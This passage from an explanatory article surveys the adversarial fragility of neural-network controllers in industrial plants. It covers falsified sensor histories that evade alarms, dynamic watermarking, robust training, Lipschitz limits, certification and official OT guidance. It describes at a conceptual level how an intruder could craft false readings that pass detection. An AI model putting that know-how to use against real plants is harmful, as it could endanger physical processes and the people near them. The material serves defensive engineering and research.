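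The usual defences against small perturbations also help less as the permitted error grows. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the readings to blur out small changes. Against conventional attacks, it improved the controllers' performance by an average of 61% when the size limit was 0.05, but by only 15% when the limit was 0.2. Training the controller alongside an attacker improved performance by 10% at the smaller limit and 8% at the larger one.

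The findings therefore give less reason to worry about fragility when an intruder can write every important reading and the plant is unstable. Like the SWaT and heater results, they also show that an alarm does not necessarily limit the intruder to small errors.

These papers don't show that every intruder can falsify readings this way. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attacker an exact simulator of the robot and practice against its controller. Khazraei and colleagues gave theirs full knowledge of the plant and access to whatever sensors he needed. An intruder who controls a single flow meter, or attacks a plant that corrects itself, can't rely on a made-up series of readings to cause damage. The controller's response to the few readings he can change therefore still matters.

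Fragility is of limited use to an intruder who must be perfectly undetectable. The history includes the commands, so such an intruder can't make unusual commands occur more often than they normally do. In the constructed tank with one faulty region, the level never reaches 0.70 m in normal operation, so the valve never opens fully at that reading. An intruder who exploited the fault would produce a history that never normally occurs, even if each reading passed a simple alarm.

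### Sensors the intruder can't reach

A single untouched sensor can expose a false history if it responds to the growing gap between reported and actual conditions. In the reactor, a thermometer on the outgoing coolant would show the rising temperature. One on the incoming coolant would not, and the intruder can leave it alone because its true reading already fits the false history. Engineers choosing which sensor to protect or wire separately should therefore consider what the plant would do without control and pick a sensor that responds to it. That sensor can also operate an independent trip.

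The results of the process can also reveal an attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the controller can't observe its true reward during an attack, but in their one-decision example, anyone who checked the rewards would see the average fall from 1 to 1/6. A plant's product quality or fuel use can provide a similar check if the measurements come from outside the compromised network, though laboratory results may arrive after the damage is done.

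### Deliberate test signals

Engineers can also check whether the readings respond to something that the intruder doesn't know. In dynamic watermarking, the actuator adds a small, secret random signal e to each command:

u(t) = u_c(t) + e(t)

where u_c is the controller's command. The signal disturbs the plant slightly, and honest readings carry its trace. Replayed readings, or readings from a simulation that leaves out e, do not. The heater experiment added its noise to the controller's internal estimate instead.

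In *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017), Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues extended the method to linear plants with several inputs and incomplete measurements. They proved that their tests detect a specified class of attacks broader than replay, and in simulations of autonomous vehicles the tests distinguished attacks from wind. *Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) considers an attacker who replaces the true readings with simulated ones that follow the plant's dynamics, much like an illusory attack. Its test compares the residuals with earlier values of the secret signal.

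Detection takes time. In the constructed tank, suppose the signal moves the valve randomly with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which changes the level by about 0.04 mm in a second. With σ = 1 mm of random variation, the number of one-second steps needed for the trace to stand out by three standard deviations is about

(3·1 / 0.04)² ≈ 5,600

or more than an hour and a half. A signal of 10 points would need less than four minutes, but would wear the valve and disturb the flow more.

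The signal only reveals an attack, as the heater's noise did. According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), staff might respond to an alarm by switching to manual control, replacing the sensor or rebooting the system. The survey also mentions a trial on a laboratory process control system. *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) proposes test signals for power grids, and *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) applies them to road vehicles.

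Secret test signals may fail against the attack that most threatens an unstable plant. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that the distortion a compromised sensor can introduce undetected is "essentially zero in a mean-square sense". But the paper defines distortion as what the false readings add to the plant's apparent noise. In a linear plant, an attacker can report the true readings minus a gap that follows the plant's own dynamics. The readings then still show the effect of the test signal, and after the first step the gap adds nothing to the apparent noise, however large it grows. This is an inference from the equations, not an experimental result.

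The signal may work better in a plant where the effect of a command depends on the plant's state, as when a valve passes more liquid at higher pressure. In such a plant, how the gap grows depends on the commands, including their secret part, so an intruder who doesn't know them can't calculate it exactly.

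## A fuel-injection model: sensitivity within ordinary noise

The false histories in the previous section could be far from the truth and still look normal. A neural network can also make large errors on readings that differ from the truth by no more than sensor noise, so fragility is a reliability problem even without an attacker.

Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, measured this sensitivity in a car-engine model developed jointly by Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Bosch. The model is a virtual sensor, a program that estimates a quantity from the readings of other sensors. It uses a time series from one sensor and a single reading from another to estimate how much fuel an injector has delivered. The network had only 32 hidden units because it had to fit into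 an engine controller. The researchers trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on another 1,000.

### Errors of one per cent

Based on the noise they had observed, Wong and colleagues allowed an error of up to 1% in each reading of the time series and 0.1% in the reading from the second sensor. The network's estimates were off by an average of 6.6% without added errors, 8.8% with random errors within these limits, and 43.9% with errors chosen to do the most harm. In one plotted example, the chosen errors raised the relative error of the estimate from 4% to 15%.

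Small injections inflate these averages because the same absolute error is a larger percentage of a small quantity. The worst-case error averaged 125% in the lowest fifth of the range. In the highest fifth it averaged 15%, compared with 2.5% without added errors.

Suppose a controller uses this estimate to set the next injection. An intruder who can falsify the raw readings by only 1% can then falsify the controller's input by something like 40%, so the estimator's fragility increases the error he can cause. If he can overwrite the estimate itself, he doesn't need that fragility. Wong and colleagues tested the estimator on stored data, not in a running engine, so their study doesn't show how such an error would affect the engine. They also say that a virtual sensor may never face a worst-case adversarial example in practice. They wanted to specify an accuracy that holds for any noise within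 the stated limits.

### Why random noise rarely finds the worst case

Independent errors mostly cancel, as in the earlier example of a linear rule with 50 readings. If the time series also has 50 equally weighted readings, and each error is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1% and +1%, the typical combined effect is about a twelfth of the worst case. The chance that the errors reach even half of the worst case in a given direction is about one in ten billion. A four-cylinder engine at 3,000 revolutions a minute makes 100 injections a second, so this would happen about once in three years of continuous running and would spoil one injection.

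Independent noise is therefore nearly harmless here. The danger comes from errors with a common cause, such as an ageing sensor or electrical interference that adds the same pattern to every time series. If that pattern resembles the one the network is most sensitive to, every estimate is wrong in the same direction, even though each reading is within its tolerance. A test with independent random errors would almost certainly miss this. Wong and colleagues' results show that such patterns exist, but not how often a real engine produces one.

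*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about wind farms. Engineers usually know how large a sensor's error can be at any moment, but rarely how the errors are correlated over time, so simulated random noise may miss the dangerous cases.

### Training against chosen errors

Adversarial training trains the network on the dangerous cases. For each example, the computer searches the permitted range for the error that makes the network's output worst, usually by following the gradient for a few steps. It then adjusts the network to do better on the altered example, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes, in its review of the field, an early version for reinforcement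 learning that periodically added such altered observations to the stored experience from which the policy learned.

Quick and colleagues applied the idea to two simulated turbines, one behind the other. The controller turns the turbines slightly out of the wind so that the front one's wake disturbs the rear one less. The attacker was a second neural network that could change every reading within limits. With a controller trained on random noise, the worst attack cut power to 39% below what the turbines produced without steering. Under attack, the best controller from adversarial training still produced 7.9% more than without steering. In one attack on the noise-trained controller, false readings that included zero power from the rear turbine led it to call for angles that would probably have broken a real machine.

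The attacker could change the wind-speed reading by up to 4 m/s, a large error when the wind blew at 6 to 7 m/s. Adversarial training can evidently help against large errors too, but the true wind direction varied by only six degrees, so the controller may partly have learned to rely less on its readings. Quick and colleagues warn that retraining from other random starting points would almost certainly change the results. Some of their controllers also lost the ability to steer well when the readings were correct.

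They also included a conventional controller, which calculates the angles from a model of the wakes. Several attacks reduced its output to about the level without steering. Its output could hardly fall further, because the researchers let it position the turbines relative to the true wind direction. Comparing it with the learned controllers therefore doesn't fairly measure what fragility adds.

The main weakness of adversarial training is that the search may miss the worst error.

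### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Engineers can instead build the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen limit γ. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can a chain of those layers, and multiplying the chain's output by γ keeps the network's constant at or below γ. This limit holds whatever data the network is trained on.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested this on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing up and hold upright. An unrestricted policy scored −153 and one with a limit of 4 scored −157, where zero would be perfect, so the limit barely reduced performance. When small, deliberately chosen errors were added to the readings, the unrestricted policy could not hold the pendulum upright, while the restricted one only let it sway. The same happened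 when the readings arrived a tenth of a second late, which can occur without an attacker. A limit of 3 was too tight and made control worse, because swinging up a pendulum well requires some abrupt changes of command.

How the limit is built in also matters. The most common method scales each layer's weights separately, which often leaves the network's actual constant far below the limit and restricts the network more than necessary. In the video game Pong, policies built this way never learned to win when the limit was 20 or less. A more flexible design made policies more robust while keeping their performance when there was no attack.

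In process control, Tan and Wu (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, used such a network to model a simulated reactor with a heat-releasing reaction, operated at a point that is unstable without control. Their controller uses model predictive control, which chooses commands by calculating their effect over the next few steps. They added noise to the training data and compared ordinary networks with restricted ones of the same size:

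| | Ordinary networks | Restricted networks |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 245 to 929 | about 1.1 |
| Mean squared test error | 0.005 to 0.031 | 0.00001 to 0.00004 |

With the ordinary network, the commands oscillated strongly and the reactor did not settle properly, whereas with the restricted one they were close to those from an exact model.

This is good evidence that fragility can come from fitting noise, and that limiting the model's sensitivity can improve accuracy. It is weaker evidence about security, because Tan and Wu did not falsify the readings of the running reactor, and they used very large networks, which fit noise easily. The limit also applies only to the model, so the part of the controller that chooses the commands can still switch abruptly from one plan to another after a small change in a reading. *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and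 Efficient Process Modeling* (2024) extends the approach to networks with memory and applies them to chemical processes and energy systems.

### Certification by propagating ranges

A certificate is a calculated bound on what a particular network can output when its inputs vary within a given range. The simplest method passes the range through the network one layer at a time. Take two readings a and b, each known to be between 0.49 and 0.51, and a network with two hidden units:

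h₁ = max(0, a + b − 0.9)

h₂ = max(0, a − b + 0.1)

output = 0.5 + 5·h₁ − 5·h₂

Both hidden units must lie between 0.08 and 0.12. The output is highest, at 0.7, when h₁ is 0.12 and h₂ is 0.08, and lowest, at 0.3, when those values are swapped. These bounds hold for every permitted error, and calculating them required no search for attacks.

The bound is correct but too wide. Raising a raises both hidden units, and their effects on the output cancel. The actual output is 10·b − 4.5, which ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6. The method does not account for this connection, and in a deep network the resulting errors multiply at each layer. More elaborate methods account for some of the connections. An exact method treats each combination of on and off units as a separate case. The fuel network could have 2^32 cases, about 4.3 billion, but most of its units cannot switch within so narrow a range. Wong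 and colleagues' solver took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 test examples, or about a second each.

They also used a fast bound during training. If l and u are the lowest and highest estimates that the bound allows and y is the correct quantity, the worst squared error is at most

max( (l − y)², (u − y)² )

Their robust training reduces this value directly, whereas adversarial training reduces the error only on the attacks it finds. For the last row of the following table, they applied robust training only to injections above 60% of the maximum, where accuracy matters most. All figures are mean relative errors.

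| Training | No added error | Random errors | Worst found by search | Exact worst case | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% | 50.1% |
| With random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Robust for large injections | 6.5% | 8.2% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 38.8% |

Robust training cut the worst case by almost two-thirds but raised the normal error by more than half. Judged by average error alone, it pays only if at least one estimate in eight meets its worst case, since

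6.6·(1 − p) + 45.6·p = 10.8·(1 − p) + 16.5·p

gives p ≈ 0.13. Ordinary noise comes nowhere near that. The case for robust training in this engine therefore rests on the value of a guarantee, or on a few large errors doing much more damage than many small ones.

The targeted version is easier to justify because, for large injections, it lowered the guaranteed error from 17.8% to 10.7% while raising the normal error only from 2.7% to 3%.

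### What a certificate leaves out

The guaranteed 16.5% is the average worst-case error over 1,000 test examples, so individual estimates could be off by more. For the smallest injections, the robust network's worst-case error still averaged 34.5%. The guarantee covers only those 1,000 examples, and the error could be larger under a new engine condition.

A guarantee for errors of up to 1% does not apply if an intruder changes a reading by 5%. A Lipschitz limit applies to errors of any size, but for large ones it may allow every command.

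Drift can also push a sensor's error outside the range a certificate covers. In the heater experiment, an alarm limit of 0.165 °C let the reading drift several degrees from the true temperature. An engineer who assumed the error could not exceed the alarm limit would have certified the controller for too small a range of errors.

Finally, most certificates describe a single evaluation of the network and leave out the plant it controls. The constructed tank controller that held the valve 52% open above 0.66 m could get a good certificate, even though its tank can overflow without any attack.

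### Verifying the whole loop

Like Wang and colleagues' test on the simulated pole, closed-loop verification treats the controller and a model of the plant as one system. The engineer chooses a function V of the plant's state that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it, and a limit ρ. A program then tries to prove that

V(next state) ≤ ρ

for every current state with V ≤ ρ and every permitted disturbance. If it succeeds, a plant that starts inside the region stays there.

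For the constructed tank, V could be the squared distance from the setpoint of 0.65 m, with a region from 0.64 to 0.66 m. If readings can be wrong by up to 1 cm, the proportional controller passes, as does the controller with a single faulty region. The controller with repeated faults fails under the same error.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train the controller and V together. They search for states and disturbances that violate the conditions, train on those, and then run a separate program to verify the result. That program calculates bounds over a box of states and disturbances, and splits the box into smaller ones where the bounds are too wide to decide. Besides the condition above, it can check that

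V(next state) − V(current state) ≤ γ²·|d|² − |e|²

where d is the disturbance and e the deviation that matters to the engineer. Added up over time for a plant that starts at its target, this means that the total of |e|² is at most γ² times the total of |d|². The certified region was up to 78 times as large as the one from an older method that replaces the network's curves with simpler bounds.

An engineer could include a bounded sensor error among the disturbances and use this method to answer the question that a certificate for one evaluation leaves open. The plant model must be accurate to within a stated uncertainty. Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on two numerical examples, and a plant with dozens of readings would be much harder. The method also still assumes a limit on the size of the error.

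### Robust training and the other defences

Authenticated communication removes much of the need for such a limit. The sensor sends each reading with a short code calculated from the reading, a message counter and a secret key. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects any message whose code is wrong. An intruder on the network then cannot change a reading without the controller rejecting it, whether the change is 0.05 °C or 50 °C, and the controller can use the counter to detect replayed messages. Authentication does not help if the intruder has taken over the device that holds the key or warms the thermometer by hand.

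| Defence | What it limits | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training or a Lipschitz limit | The effect of errors up to a chosen size, including noise | Large false readings, accumulated drift | Sometimes accuracy; computing during training |
| Authenticated communication | Changes of any size on the network | Compromised sensors, physical tampering, noise | New devices, management of keys |
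| Stateful alarm | Lasting differences between reading and prediction | Slow drift, consistent false histories | A plant model, false alarms |
| Independent trip | The particular accident for which engineers designed it | Slow wear, poor quality, attacks meant to stop the plant | Extra hardware, testing, lost production |

Robust training is the weakest of the four defenses against an intruder who can write large values, but it may be the only one that helps before harm occurs when the threat is the correlated noise in the fuel example. Authentication would not catch that noise because the messages are genuine. Each reading is within its tolerance, so an alarm set to tolerate the noise may not go off, and a trip would act only once the engine was in danger.

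A vendor can pay to train a network robustly once and install it in many plants, while each plant has to pay to replace its own old sensors and manage its own keys. Even at a low price, robust training is not a substitute for those measures, because it leaves the intruder's access unchanged.

### Official guidance

The main official document on learned systems in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The document's recommendations are voluntary. Its worked example is a model that predicts generator failures rather than one that sets a valve, but several of the recommendations apply directly to learned controllers.

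The agencies advise owners to check first whether an established method would work. They want owners to minimize active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Owners should set thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control, define safe operating bounds, and watch for anomalies. They should test the AI system on separate equipment before it goes live, and plan for its failure in their safety procedures. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest safety limits or alternative sensors as points where a person can intervene. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system lasting access to the network.

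The agencies' document mentions adversarial inputs once, as an example of an attack that owners should include in their threat models. The agencies recommend regularly trying to break the system, but they don't recommend robust training or a certificate. They note that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. An owner who follows the document would therefore have conventional control to fall back on, but might never learn how much a 1% error can change a command.

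Newer guidance focuses on access. Zero trust means assuming that intruders are already inside a network and verifying every user, device and message. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, describes April guidance on applying it to industrial systems, where old equipment, safety requirements and the need to keep running make it harder. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency has since issued its own version, mainly for defence and national security systems.

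Many plants lack much simpler protection. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that the recent attacks reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were on the internet when they should not have been, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated computers. An industry coalition has asked CISA to require basic security standards for the operational technology that federal agencies own.
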